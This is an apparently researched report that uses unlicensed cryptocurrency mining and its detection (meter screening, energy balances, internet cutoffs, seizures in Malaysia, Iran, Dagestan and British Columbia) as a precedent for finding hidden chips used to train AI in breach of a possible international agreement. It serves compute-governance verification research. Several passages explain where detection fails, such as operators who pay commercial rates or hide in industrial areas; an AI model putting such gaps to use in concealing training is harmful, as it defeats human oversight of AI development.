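# Unlicensed cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for finding hidden AI training

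## What is unlicensed cryptocurrency mining, and why compare it with hidden AI training?

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that maintain the record of a digital currency such as Bitcoin, and receive newly issued coins in return. Unlicensed miners operate without a legally required permit, steal electricity, or buy it at a price meant for other users. Several governments have spent years looking for their machines. That experience is relevant to whether anyone could find the computers used for secret AI training if a law or an international agreement limited the training of powerful AI systems.

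### What a mining machine does

Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record. To win, a computer must find a number that, combined with the batch and put through a fixed formula, gives a result below a set target. The computer can only guess, and each guess has the same tiny chance of success. The winner collects new coins and transaction fees. A miner's chance of winning therefore depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, known as the hashrate. A country's share of world mining is the total hashrate of its machines divided by the world total. The owner of a few machines might wait years for a win, so most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and splits the reward. Their machines have to stay in contact with the pool over the internet, and that traffic can reveal where the machines are.

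Early miners used ordinary computers. They began using graphics processors in late 2010 and chips designed only for the mining calculation in 2013, according to EPRI (2025), the American electric utilities' research institute. A mining machine is a box full of these chips, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), and it cannot train an AI model. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of 49 firms with nearly half of Bitcoin's hashrate, put the industry's efficiency in June 2024 at 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. At that rate, a machine drawing 3.3 kilowatts makes about 117 trillion guesses a second.

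A mining machine earns money only while it runs, and it ages quickly. The Cambridge survey projected that miners would retire 11% of the hashrate by the end of 2024. Licensed firms do switch off when electricity prices jump, but not for long. In 2023, the surveyed firms cut their use by 888 million kilowatt-hours, between 1% and 2% of what they consumed. A miner who steals power doesn't pay for it, so he has even less reason to stop.

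Miners go where power is cheap because almost nothing else about a location matters as much. A coin fetches the same price everywhere, and a mine can operate in a basic building. Electricity made up more than 80% of the surveyed firms' cash operating costs, at a median price of 4.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Profits also shrink on a schedule, since Bitcoin's rules periodically halve the issue of new coins, most recently in April 2024. After a halving, free electricity is attractive to a small operator with old machines. The telecoms researcher Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri went further in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), saying that "mining only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen". That is too strong as a general rule. Bitcoin's yearly electricity use rose from 138 to about 190 billion kilowatt-hours in the 18 months to December 2025, according to preliminary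 Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, and most of the firms behind those figures pay their bills.

### Kilowatts, kilowatt-hours and load factor

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast a device uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit used on electricity bills, is the amount a one-kilowatt device uses in an hour. One mining machine draws about 3.3 kW. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated this figure from Iranian data by dividing the 800 megawatts (800,000 kW) that the head of the state grid company attributed to seized machines by the number of machines, 240,000. Over a 730-hour month, such a machine uses about 2,400 kWh, which costs about $108 at the median price in the Cambridge survey.

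Average load is the energy used over a period divided by the number of hours in it. An American household averages about 1.2 kW, so one mining machine uses nearly as much electricity as three homes.

Load factor is average load divided by peak load. A workshop that draws 6.6 kW for twelve hours a day and nothing at night uses the same 2,400 kWh a month as the mining machine and gets the same bill. But its load factor is 0.5, which Parshall gives as typical of a business, while the mining machine's is close to 1. This difference is visible in hourly meter readings but not in a monthly bill.

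### Three offences under one name

News reports tend to use "illegal mining" for three offences, and a miner can commit any one of them without the other two.

Stealing power means taking it without letting the meter record it. In Makhachkala, in southern Russia, police and utility staff found 620 mining machines in a garage under an apartment block, with connections that ran around the meters. The owner stands accused of stealing 1.75 million kWh. (At 3.3 kW apiece, the machines would have needed only about five weeks to use that much.)

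Misusing a tariff is different because all the electricity is metered and paid for, but at too low a rate. In the Siberian region of Irkutsk, miners put machines in houses and pay the household rate, so the only loss is the difference between that and the business rate. One Irkutsk cottage used up to 90,000 kWh a month, twenty times the average for its settlement. The usual remedy is to bill the owner again at the business rate, or to sue.

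Some miners pay for their electricity but lack permission to mine. Chelan County, in Washington State, had identified 28 unauthorised operations by March 2018, and Parshall describes the operators as mostly paying customers who ran dense electrical loads without the utility's approval. The utility could still report such loads as power theft, on the grounds that a commercial use should have paid a higher rate. Officials as well as journalists conflate unauthorised mining with power theft.

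In Russia, mining without registration and stealing electricity are separate offences. Since November 2024, a private person may mine without registering only if they use less than 6,000 kWh a month. Since January 2025, the cheapest band of the federal household tariff has ended at 3,900 kWh a month. In a region that allows mining, and not counting the home's other appliances, one machine using 2,400 kWh a month stays under both limits. Two machines use 4,800 kWh, which needs no registration, but the electricity above 3,900 kWh costs more per unit. Three use 7,200 kWh, so the owner must register, and an owner who doesn't is mining without a permit even if they pay everything they owe. Wiring even one machine around the meter is theft, although one machine needs no registration.

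The offence depends on the country. Mining is legal in most of Southeast Asia, and Qiang Tang, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told DW that the real problem there is power theft. In China, which banned mining in 2021, a miner who pays full price for electricity still breaks the law. "Grey" mining means unlicensed mining that officials know about and leave alone, but Russian newspapers use the term for unregistered mining on a household electricity tariff, whether or not officials tolerate it.

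These distinctions affect who looks for unlicensed miners. Theft and tariff abuse cost a power company money, so it has its own motive to search. A paying customer without a permit costs the company much less and may even be profitable.

### Why a limit on AI training would need a search for chips

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Computers run through large amounts of data and, after each batch, slightly adjust the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Training needs specialised chips, which researchers count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia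 H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

No international agreement limits training today, but several drafts exist. The most detailed on how to find chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building superhuman AI. There Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would have been over the limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The reason for so low a number lies in the time a cluster needs to reach the ban:

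| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours |

Clandestine training is training in secret, in breach of such a rule. To prevent it, inspectors would have to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this includes existing chips, even though new production will soon make them a small part of the total, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips rather than their share. According to the table, a thousand untracked chips could be enough to break the limit in under two weeks. Voluntary declarations would not solve the problem, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. With current technology, inspectors also cannot check what a chip is doing without first knowing where it is.

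A large number of chips could be missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could account for much of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. In their analysis, finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted size of a training run falls. If it fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them.

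### What the two activities share

Mining and training both turn electricity into computation, and both can be done in an ordinary-looking building. Investigators in Russia have found mines in chicken coops, a paper mill and a disused petrol station, according to DL News' *Investigators find scores of crypto mining farms disguised as chicken coops*. Police in southern Siberia found 21 machines in packing crates in a forest. A small AI site could be about as inconspicuous. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kW, as much as eight mining machines. By that estimate, the machines in the forest drew more power than two such clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units of a kind already found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

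Few writers have compared hidden AI training with unlicensed cryptocurrency mining. Wasil and colleagues looked for a precedent for each of ten ways to check an AI agreement, and for monitoring electricity they chose economists' tests of China's reported growth against its power use. Parshall, writing in November 2026, uses mining as evidence that utilities could find hidden AI chips, since they have found hidden mines and cannabis farms that drew less power than 16 of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, point out that mines could be confused with AI data centres. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and their flat, continuous demand looks much like an AI data centre's on a utility's records. The two views are compatible because a cluster in a suburban house stands out from its neighbours, while a 10-megawatt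 site is one of many large users, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills.

Parshall points out a weakness in the evidence, which is that almost all the hidden loads in his collection involved theft or a household account used for commercial work, so the utility had its own reason to look. A secret AI project would have little reason to do either. A 16-chip cluster uses about 228,000 kWh a year, which would cost roughly $10,000 at the miners' median price, compared with half a million dollars for the chips. Its operators could easily afford the full commercial rate. They would then be much more like the miners of Chelan County than those of Makhachkala, and the mining record has the least information about paying customers without a permit.

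### What each case tests

Malaysia's national power company, Tenaga Nasional, is capable and wants to find unlicensed mines, which cost it more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025. Police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials also take part in the crackdown. Malaysia is therefore a useful standard of comparison for weaker states. If mines survive even a search like Malaysia's, a lack of equipment or will can't fully explain why they go unfound.

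Iran is useful for judging how well seizure works, because its officials have given figures both for the machines they seized and for those they believe are still running. Kazakhstan is an example of political protection, and of what a government can do about mines whose owners have powerful friends. Venezuela and Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, are examples of tolerance, since both have let mining continue for long periods despite electricity shortages.

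China's 2021 ban is the main example of miners relocating. Several Southeast Asian governments quickly welcomed those who left, but data from mining pools soon showed that many others had stayed and kept mining in secret. The ban is also the closest legal parallel to a ban on AI training, since the activity itself is the offence and paying for the electricity is no defence. Parshall's list of hidden loads includes Malaysia, Iran, Kazakhstan and China. It leaves out Abkhazia and Venezuela, where officials' willingness to find the mines is more in doubt than their ability to do so.

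## How do power companies find hidden mines?

Malaysia's national power company, Tenaga Nasional, uses most of the methods that utilities have tried for finding mines. It checks customers' meters for jumps in demand and signs of tampering. At some substations, it has begun comparing the power sent out with the power billed. It also uses drones and heat sensors, and asks the public for tips. Each method misses some mines, and several cannot find miners who pay for their power.

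### Reading customers' meters

The cheapest way to search for hidden mines is to list the customers who use the most electricity, based on readings the company already collects for billing. Sacramento's municipal utility, in California, gave police lists of homes that might be growing cannabis. According to court filings cited by Parshall, the threshold for being listed fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. A single mining machine uses about 2,400 kWh a month, so an average American home with one machine would exceed the 2023 threshold.

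Russian officials have said that inspectors visit a flat if it uses more than 30–40% of its apartment building's electricity. This test works better in small buildings, because the same few machines would use a smaller share of a large building's electricity.

Utilities also compare each customer's electricity use with that customer's past use. A cooperative in Kentucky examines any account that uses less than half, or more than one and a half times, what it used in the same period a year earlier. The lower limit is meant to catch customers who start to bypass the meter, because they appear to use less. This test is little help in finding a mine that opens with a new tenancy, since the new tenant has no history.

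A utility with hourly meter readings can also search for the steady electricity use typical of mining machines. The Russian telecoms company MTS runs a statistical model on smart-meter data and says it has found several hundred illegal mines this way since the start of 2024. Steady use is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove mining, because a cold store also runs day and night.

All of these screens miss electricity that never passes through the meter. A miner who takes power upstream of the meter appears to use a normal or low amount. Smart meters can help catch some of this theft by sending an alert when someone tampers with them. CenterPoint, a Texas utility that uses these alerts, investigates about 3,000 possible thefts a month, and its crews confirm 50% to 60% of those they visit. But a thief can connect to the supply line without touching the meter. Malaysia's Energy Commission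 (2022) described a raid on miners who had done this.

### How an energy balance works

Utilities use an energy balance to find power that bypasses customers' meters. The utility puts its own meter on a transformer or at the start of a feeder, then subtracts the total recorded by the customers' meters downstream. Some of the difference is heat lost in the wires. Apart from meter and billing errors, the rest is power that nobody has paid for.

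Suppose a transformer supplies about 110 households that use the average American amount of electricity, and it loses 4% of its output as heat. Then someone on the street starts running five mining machines, which together use 12,000 kWh a month. The table leaves out the small extra heat loss they cause.

| kWh in a month | No mine | Five machines, power stolen | Five machines, power paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
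| Transformer's meter | 100,000 | 112,000 | 112,000 |
| Customers' meters, added up | 96,000 | 96,000 | 108,000 |
| Gap | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Gap as a share of supply | 4.0% | 14.3% | 3.6% |

A miner who steals electricity widens the gap between the two readings by the amount he steals, but one who pays for his 12,000 kWh adds the same amount to both readings and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap then becomes a smaller share of supply, which makes the street look slightly less suspicious. A miner who misuses the household tariff also leaves the gap unchanged, because his meter records all the electricity he uses and only the price is wrong.

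Small thefts can leave losses within the normal range. China's State Grid generally accepted a monthly loss of up to 7% on the area served by one transformer, according to a patent filed by one of its subsidiaries. On the street in the table, one machine on stolen power would raise the loss to 6.3%, which is within that limit, but two would raise it to 8.4%.

A balance over a larger area is less sensitive. In British Columbia, a feeder serves about 1,300 customers on average. If they all used as much as the households in the table, the five machines would account for only about 1% of the feeder's supply, and errors in estimating heat losses can be that large. A British study found that calculations from half-hourly readings underestimated losses on local lines by 9% to 24%, which Parshall calculates is an error of 0.4% to 1% of the power supplied. Parshall found no measurement of the smallest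 theft a utility can detect on a real feeder. The best result comes from a tiny network of 525 homes in Haiti, where researchers left out some meters to imitate theft and could detect 40 watts in a total load of 2.5 kilowatts.

Looking for a sudden jump in the gap avoids part of this problem, because a fixed error is the same before and after the jump. But a mine that was already running when the utility installed its meter causes no jump.

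Even a clear result only narrows the search to an area, and someone still has to find the building. In a case from China that Parshall cites, a local State Grid unit noticed a high loss on one transformer. Staff compared the past electricity use of the customers it served, then sent a team along the line with infrared and electrical testing equipment. Other utilities calculate an energy balance but don't use it to search. Brazil's regulator requires one for every medium-voltage feeder, mainly to set tariffs. In 2023, 6.7% of the energy entering the country's distribution networks went unbilled because of theft, faulty metering and similar causes.

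### Heat, internet traffic and complaints

A mining machine turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its building needs strong ventilation and may be warm on the outside. Malaysian inspectors look for this heat with drones and handheld thermal devices. Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister and energy minister, said they use them at "suspected hotspots", according to The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026), so inspectors usually have a building or street in mind before they start. A bakery or laundry can also have a warm roof, and the heat does not show whether the owner pays for the electricity. www1.ru's *Dozens of Illegal Crypto Farms Discovered in Dagestan* (2025) reports that some miners in Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia, have put their machines underground, which may leave little heat to detect from the air.

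Tracing internet traffic works whether or not the miner pays for electricity. Anyone with access to network records can list the internet addresses that contact known mining pools, as Chinese authorities did after the 2021 ban. Power companies don't hold these records and need help from internet providers, who also have to match each internet address to a street address. The method misses miners who use pools that investigators don't know about or who reach a pool through an intermediary.

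Many finds begin when a person notices something. Parshall found a count of where leads come from for only one country, Britain. In 2013, five British electricity suppliers got 26% of their theft leads from the people who read meters and 21% from those who maintain them. Another 24% came from tip-offs, police and other sources, and 8% came from data analysis. The share from data analysis has probably grown as smart meters have spread.

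Miners attract complaints because they overload local wiring. The Malaysian raid of 2022 followed reports of frequent power cuts. Residents' complaints about unstable voltage led to the discovery of the 620 machines in the Makhachkala garage. A mine in an empty house in the Malaysian state of Melaka disrupted the supply to three neighbours, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026). A mine on a line that can carry its load produces no such complaints.

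Tips from the public may be as good as a company's own leads. The Spanish utility Endesa confirmed fraud in about 20% of the inspections that followed a public tip in 2024, against about 17% of all its inspections. Finding a mine usually takes several weeks to several months, according to the Russian trade publication ComNews. In July 2026, Malaysian police raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026).

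### Malaysia's totals

Fadillah told parliament in a written answer in November 2025 that Tenaga Nasional had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss* (2025) puts the loss at 4.57 billion ringgit. On 27 November, Fadillah gave higher totals of 14,489 premises and 5.14 billion ringgit.

The increase is odd because it implies losses of about RM860,000 for each added site (RM570 million across 662 premises), when the average had been RM330,000. The later total may include other kinds of theft, since The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) describes the losses as only "mostly linked" to mining.

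News reports also disagree about whether all 14,489 premises were mines. The Star's article describes Tenaga Nasional as "uncovering" them, while Malaysiakini's *TNB suffers RM5.1b in losses from power theft, says Fadillah* reports that officials inspected them in 91 special operations, a count that could include premises that were not mines. A Malay-language report, *TNB rugi RM5.14 bilion akibat kecurian elektrik*, quotes Fadillah as saying that officials raided and inspected 14,489 premises that were carrying out the activity, which implies that all of them were mines.

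Few of these finds led to a criminal case. The 14,489 premises led to 77 investigation papers, about one for every 190. The home ministry separately counted 3,049 police raids, 75,578 seized machines and 629 arrests from 2022 to May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every five raids. The law allows a fine of up to RM1 million and five years in prison for a first offence, but officers often find machines and no people, as they did at the Melaka house.

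The name on the electricity account may not identify the miner either. By November 2025, Fadillah knew of 85 cases in which someone had misused another person's identity. Landlords who leave the account in their own name can face bills of hundreds of thousands of ringgit for a tenant's mine. Tenaga Nasional now checks applicants' fingerprints and identity cards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *RM5.14bil losses for TNB due to power theft* (2025). The company also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises, which it uses to choose where to inspect. The database is much less useful for finding people who have never been suspected than for finding repeat offenders.

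The size of the reported losses is hard to check. Officials estimated that the Melaka house took RM8,000 of electricity a month. Two houses raided in Kuantan in May 2026 took about RM34,000 a month between them, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At those rates, a house would need 19 to 41 months to reach the national average loss of RM330,000. Many mines may have run for years, or a few very large ones may have raised the average. The estimates may also be too high.

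The Star's *More than RM400mil lost to electricity theft* (2025) gives an official figure of 218,852 claims that Tenaga Nasional made for electricity theft of every kind from 2017 to 2024, worth about RM440 million in all. The reported losses from mining alone are ten times as large, which adds to the doubt about them. Both figures can be right only if the company never claimed most of its mining losses. The telecoms researcher Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri told DW that the mining total was probably a lower bound, because it leaves out sites that inspectors have not found. He may well be right about the number of mines, even if the estimated loss for each known mine is too high.

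### More theft, or better detection?

Malaysia's smart meters revealed 379 thefts in 2021, and the count rose every year after that, to 647, 909, 1,298 and then 1,900 in 2025. Fadillah attributed the rise to better technology and told parliament that detection had been limited without it (Malay Mail, 2026). In Melaka, mining cases rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, which a state official took as a sign that mining was becoming more active. Either better detection or more mining could explain each increase.

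Fadillah's explanation is more plausible for the smart-meter cases. A company that installs millions of new meters will find thefts it used to miss, even if the number of thieves stays the same. By 2025, Peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million of these meters. Cases per installed meter would be a better guide than the raw count, but calculating that requires the number of meters in each year.

The smart-meter count is of little use for measuring mining because it covers theft of all kinds. Its 5,133 cases cost about RM8,000 each, or RM41 million together, which is less than 1% of the RM5.14 billion total. Most of the money attributed to mining must therefore come from cases outside this count.

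Melaka's reported losses nearly tripled along with its cases, from RM10.46 million in 2024 to RM29.63 million in 2025. The average loss per case barely changed, from RM348,700 to RM348,600. Real mines vary in size and in how long they run, so such similar averages suggest that someone may have calculated the losses by multiplying the number of cases by a standard amount. If so, the loss figures add no evidence beyond the case count for the official's view that theft grew.

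Malaysia's national estimates do not show that theft by miners is growing. In May 2026, a deputy energy minister put the cost at RM700 million a year, while the earlier total of RM4.57 billion works out at about RM800 million a year. The difference is not good evidence of a fall, because nobody has published how either estimate was made. Inspectors are finding more theft, but the figures do not establish whether more is taking place. An estimate of all unbilled power, made the same way each year, would be better evidence.

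### Cutting off the internet in Dagestan

Engineers in Dagestan estimated the scale of hidden mining in two villages without locating the machines. Balakhani and Maidanskoye had frequent power cuts, and a local substation had been overloaded by 60% for two years. Internet and mobile providers agreed to switch off service in both villages briefly while the regional grid company, Dagenergo, watched the load, which fell by 3.2 megawatts. Arsen Gadzhiev, then head of Dagenergo, said this meant about 900 mining machines could be operating there, according to Caucasian Knot's *Untsukul Hospital staff have achieved normalization of electricity supply* (2025).

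The villages have 849 household accounts, so the drop came to almost 3.8 kW per household, about three times the average load of an American home. A drop this large is hard to attribute to anything except mining. If every household had also stopped using 100 watts of televisions and computers, that would account for under 3% of it. The test probably missed any mine with another connection, such as a satellite link. The published account describes a single test with no comparison village, so 900 is a rough figure.

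Unlike an energy balance, this method also detects machines whose owners pay for electricity, since those machines lose contact with their pool too. But it cuts off everyone else's internet and doesn't show which buildings contain the machines. By May 2025, raids in the surrounding district had uncovered 35 cases of electricity use without a contract, and authorities had penalised 30 people. A year later, inspectors were still finding mines in the two villages. They seized 20 machines in Balakhani in May 2026, according to www1.ru's *20 Miners and Off-Grid Connection* (2026), and found 90 and then 26 in Maidanskoye in June, according to Caucasian Knot's *An illegal mining farm was discovered in Dagestan* (2026). Those 136 machines amount to 15% of the estimated 900. They may have escaped the earlier raids or arrived after them.

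An energy balance would have been of limited use here. Dagestan's leader, Sergei Melikov, put energy losses in the Untsukul network at 80%. When losses are that high, a balance confirms that theft is widespread but gives little help in deciding which buildings to inspect. It works better when one large mine causes most of the losses on a line. Dagenergo's engineers found such a mine in Makhachkala after noticing an overloaded line with losses of about 70%, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*.

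Dagenergo has also drawn a weaker conclusion from load alone. ForkLog's *Dagestan Bitcoin Miners Urged to Shut Down During Cold Spell* reports that the company blamed miners for sharp, short rises in demand during a cold spell. But mines that run around the clock raise demand by a steady amount, and electric heaters are at least as likely to cause a sharp rise in cold weather.

### How British Columbia cut power theft

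The best record of a fall in electricity theft comes from a search for cannabis growers in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Illegal growers used strong lamps indoors, and more than 60% of them stole the electricity. The public utility, BC Hydro, used three independent methods to estimate the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2006. A later analysis estimated it at 850 GWh a year, at a cost of about 105 million Canadian dollars. That is an average load of 97 megawatts, equal to the load of 29,000 mining machines. It was only 1.6% of the electricity BC Hydro sold, and about a seventh of what the company recorded as line losses and its own use.

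Parshall estimates from police records of the lamps at each site that 3,000 to 4,800 growers were stealing power at the peak. Counting fans and cooling as well would lower the estimate to between 1,200 and 1,700. BC Hydro recorded 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010. Parshall thinks this was perhaps a tenth of the sites.

BC Hydro then installed smart meters across the province and analysed their data together with readings from transformers. By 2016 it reported that theft had fallen by more than 80%. An opposition politician disputed the company's figures at the time. If the figures are right, thieves were still taking about 170 GWh a year.

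Feeder monitoring accounts for little of this reduction, because most of the monitoring began too late. Theft had been declining since 2012, but BC Hydro did not begin to use feeder data in its search until October 2014, and it introduced balances across its feeders in the financial year that ended in March 2016. Its software supplier did not plan to release the full version until late 2016. Because theft was already falling, the company had also cut the project from 30,000 measurement points to about 9,000, or roughly six per feeder. The smart meters and the analysis of meter and transformer data explain most of the early fall. Feeder balances may have helped afterwards, but no published figure separates their effect.

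An 80% fall in theft also does not necessarily mean an 80% fall in cannabis growing. Nearly 40% of growers were not stealing, and a balance could not have found them. BC Hydro would have counted a thief who began to pay his bill as a success, even if he grew as much cannabis as before.

### Why utilities look for unpaid power

Nearly all of these finds involved electricity theft or a misused household tariff, and the chance to recover the lost revenue also influences which detection methods utilities develop. BC Hydro said theft detection had paid for its share of the smart-meter programme within 12 months. A utility would earn nothing by using tamper alarms or energy balances to look for a miner who already pays the right price.

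Utilities could find paying miners by screening for high or steady electricity use, but how a utility uses the results depends on what it stands to gain. In Irkutsk, where miners misuse the household tariff, the electricity retailer filed 1,491 suits against them in the five years to August 2023, of which courts had granted 855. By August 2025, the retailer suspected more than 8,000 illegal mining sites in the region. A miner on the business tariff owes the retailer nothing more, so the retailer has no reason to count him.

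Power companies don't always search thoroughly, even for theft. Britain's energy regulator sets electricity and gas suppliers a target for finding theft and rewards them for finding it, but in 2021/22 they confirmed 17,423 cases against a target of 41,000.

Chelan County is the closest example of a power company searching for miners who pay for their electricity. Its utility watched for large, sustained jumps in use, and by March 2018 it had shut down 19 of the 28 unauthorised mines it had identified. Local news reports of how quickly it found more ranged from about three a week to two or three a day. Most of these miners paid their bills, but they put heavy loads on equipment built for homes and the utility charged them for the wear, so it too had its own reason to look for them.

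The record therefore gives no detection rate for miners who pay a commercial price and don't strain the grid. Hardly anyone has looked for them, so their absence from lists of raids doesn't mean they are rare or hard to find. Parshall expects that a utility would find such a customer only if a regulator asked it to screen its customers. China's government ordered this kind of screening in September 2021, after banning mining altogether. The order called for analysis of abnormal electricity use and visits to large data centres.

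## How much hidden mining do seizures remove?

Malaysia's totals cover only the mines that inspectors found. Iranian officials have also estimated how many machines they have not found, so Iran is the best place to judge how much hidden mining seizures remove. By the officials' most quoted figures, Iran was seizing about a tenth of its hidden machines each year up to early 2025. The number of machines still running is the least reliable figure in that calculation.

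### Cheap power and unattractive licences

*Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports an estimate by Tavanir, the state grid company, that Iranian consumers pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce. At that price, old machines that would lose money elsewhere can make a profit. In mid-2019, officials blamed unregistered mines for a 7% rise in the country's electricity use. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, describes machines found in abandoned factories, government offices and mosques, where power was free or very cheap.

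Iran's government had issued about 1,000 mining licences by 2020, but most miners still operated without one. Licensed miners pay more for electricity than factories do, and ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* reports that most illegal miners pose as industrial sites to get the cheaper rate. In May 2021, Tavanir counted only 50 licensed mining centres, which together drew 209 megawatts (MW), so many licence holders may never have opened a mine.

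That month, after blackouts in several cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September. *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* (Sykes, 2021) reported that 85% of Iranian mining was unlicensed. A seasonal ban reliably stops only the other 15%, because officials already have those mines' addresses. It also makes a licence worth less, since the holder pays more for power and then has to switch off for the summer.

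If the 85% refers to electricity, the licensed centres' 209 MW was the other 15%, so mining used about 1,400 MW in all, of which about 1,200 MW was hidden. This rough estimate is a baseline for judging the seizures that followed.

The government has used spies, police raids and paid informers to find hidden mines. Tavanir offers up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300, for a tip, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Investigators treat high electricity use and surveillance cameras at an empty-looking building as warning signs. In the southern city of Ahvaz, residents complained of falling voltage, and the local power company found 108 machines in an abandoned factory. Staff in Alborz province stopped a vehicle carrying 26 more. A mine posing as a factory is least conspicuous in a large industrial area, and Mohammad Allahdad,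 who runs Tavanir's campaign against illegal mining, said mines are especially hard to identify there.

The government has also tried to reduce the supply of machines by telling large online retailers to stop advertising them. An owner caught with unregistered machines can lose them and pay a fine of up to three times their value.

### Did anyone measure the megawatts?

In early 2025, Tavanir announced that Iran had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years. One of its deputies estimated that another 700,000 were still running (Iran International, *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, 2025). Akbar Hasan Beklou, the head of Tehran province's power distributor, gave a much lower figure, 427,000, according to the Iranian news agency WANA. Each official also gave a total in megawatts, and dividing that total by his number of machines gives the power he assumed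 or found for each one.

| Official figure | Machines | Power (MW) | kW per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized in three years to early 2025 | 240,000 | 800 | 3.3 |
| Still running, Tavanir's estimate | 700,000 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| Running, Beklou's estimate | 427,000 | 1,400 | 3.3 |
| Stopped when the internet failed, June 2025 | 900,000 | 2,400 | 2.7 |
| Seized in Tehran province | 1,465 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
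| Seized by police in four months of 2026 | 7,556 | 27 | 3.6 |

All six results are close to the 2 to 3.5 kW that Hadi Sefidmou, who heads Iran's mining oversight programme, gives as the usual range. This agreement is not evidence that the totals are right, because most of them may have been calculated from a typical machine's power in the first place. Nobody could have metered 240,000 machines after unplugging them, so Tavanir almost certainly reached 800 MW by multiplying the count by a typical machine's power. The rows with estimates of 700,000 and 427,000 machines could rest on the same multiplication, or on the reverse, with the count worked out from a guess at the megawatts. Only the June 2025 row is known to start from a measurement of load.

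The estimate of 700,000 may itself be based on the number of machines seized. In February 2025, bne IntelliNews reported estimates that three times as many machines were still active as Tavanir had seized, which would be 720,000. If someone obtained the 700,000 by tripling the seizures, then Iran's seizure of a quarter of all machines is an assumption and can't be used to measure enforcement. Tavanir's chief executive, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, said at the time that illegal mines might be using up to 3,000 MW. That would be 4.2 kW for each of the 720,000 machines, well above Sefidmou's range, so the power and machine figures probably have different origins.

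Officials also have a reason to choose a high number, because hidden miners are a more convenient explanation for blackouts than years of underinvestment. Naharnet (2024) reported that rolling blackouts affected Tehran and the provinces for weeks in October and November 2024. Allahdad blamed hidden miners for up to 20% of the power shortage in July 2025. The head of Iran's power plant association had predicted a shortage of 25,000 MW for that year, and 2,000 MW is only 8% of that.

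Reports also differ on what Beklou's estimate measures. WANA quotes him as saying that over 95% of the machines use unauthorised electricity connections, while ForkLog reports that over 95% lack a licence. A miner who poses as a factory has no mining licence but may have a meter and pay his bills, so an energy balance would not detect him.

### About a tenth a year

Iran seized 240,000 machines in three years and 700,000 were still running, so it seized 26% of the 940,000 total. The yearly rate depends on whether miners replaced the machines they lost. If they replaced none, the stock fell from 940,000 to 700,000, or about 9% a year. If they replaced all of them, the stock stayed at 700,000 and Iran seized 80,000 a year, or 11%. The same calculation with the other official counts gives a wider range.

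| Machines still running | Share seized in three years | Yearly rate, none replaced | Yearly rate, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 427,000 | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| 700,000 | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| 900,000 | 21% | 8% | 9% |

A reasonable central estimate is therefore that seizures remove a tenth of hidden mining machines a year, and a fifth is about the most these figures support. At a tenth a year, 73% of machines would remain after three years. Losses on that scale do little to independent mines as a group, though they could matter more to sites that have to train one AI model together.

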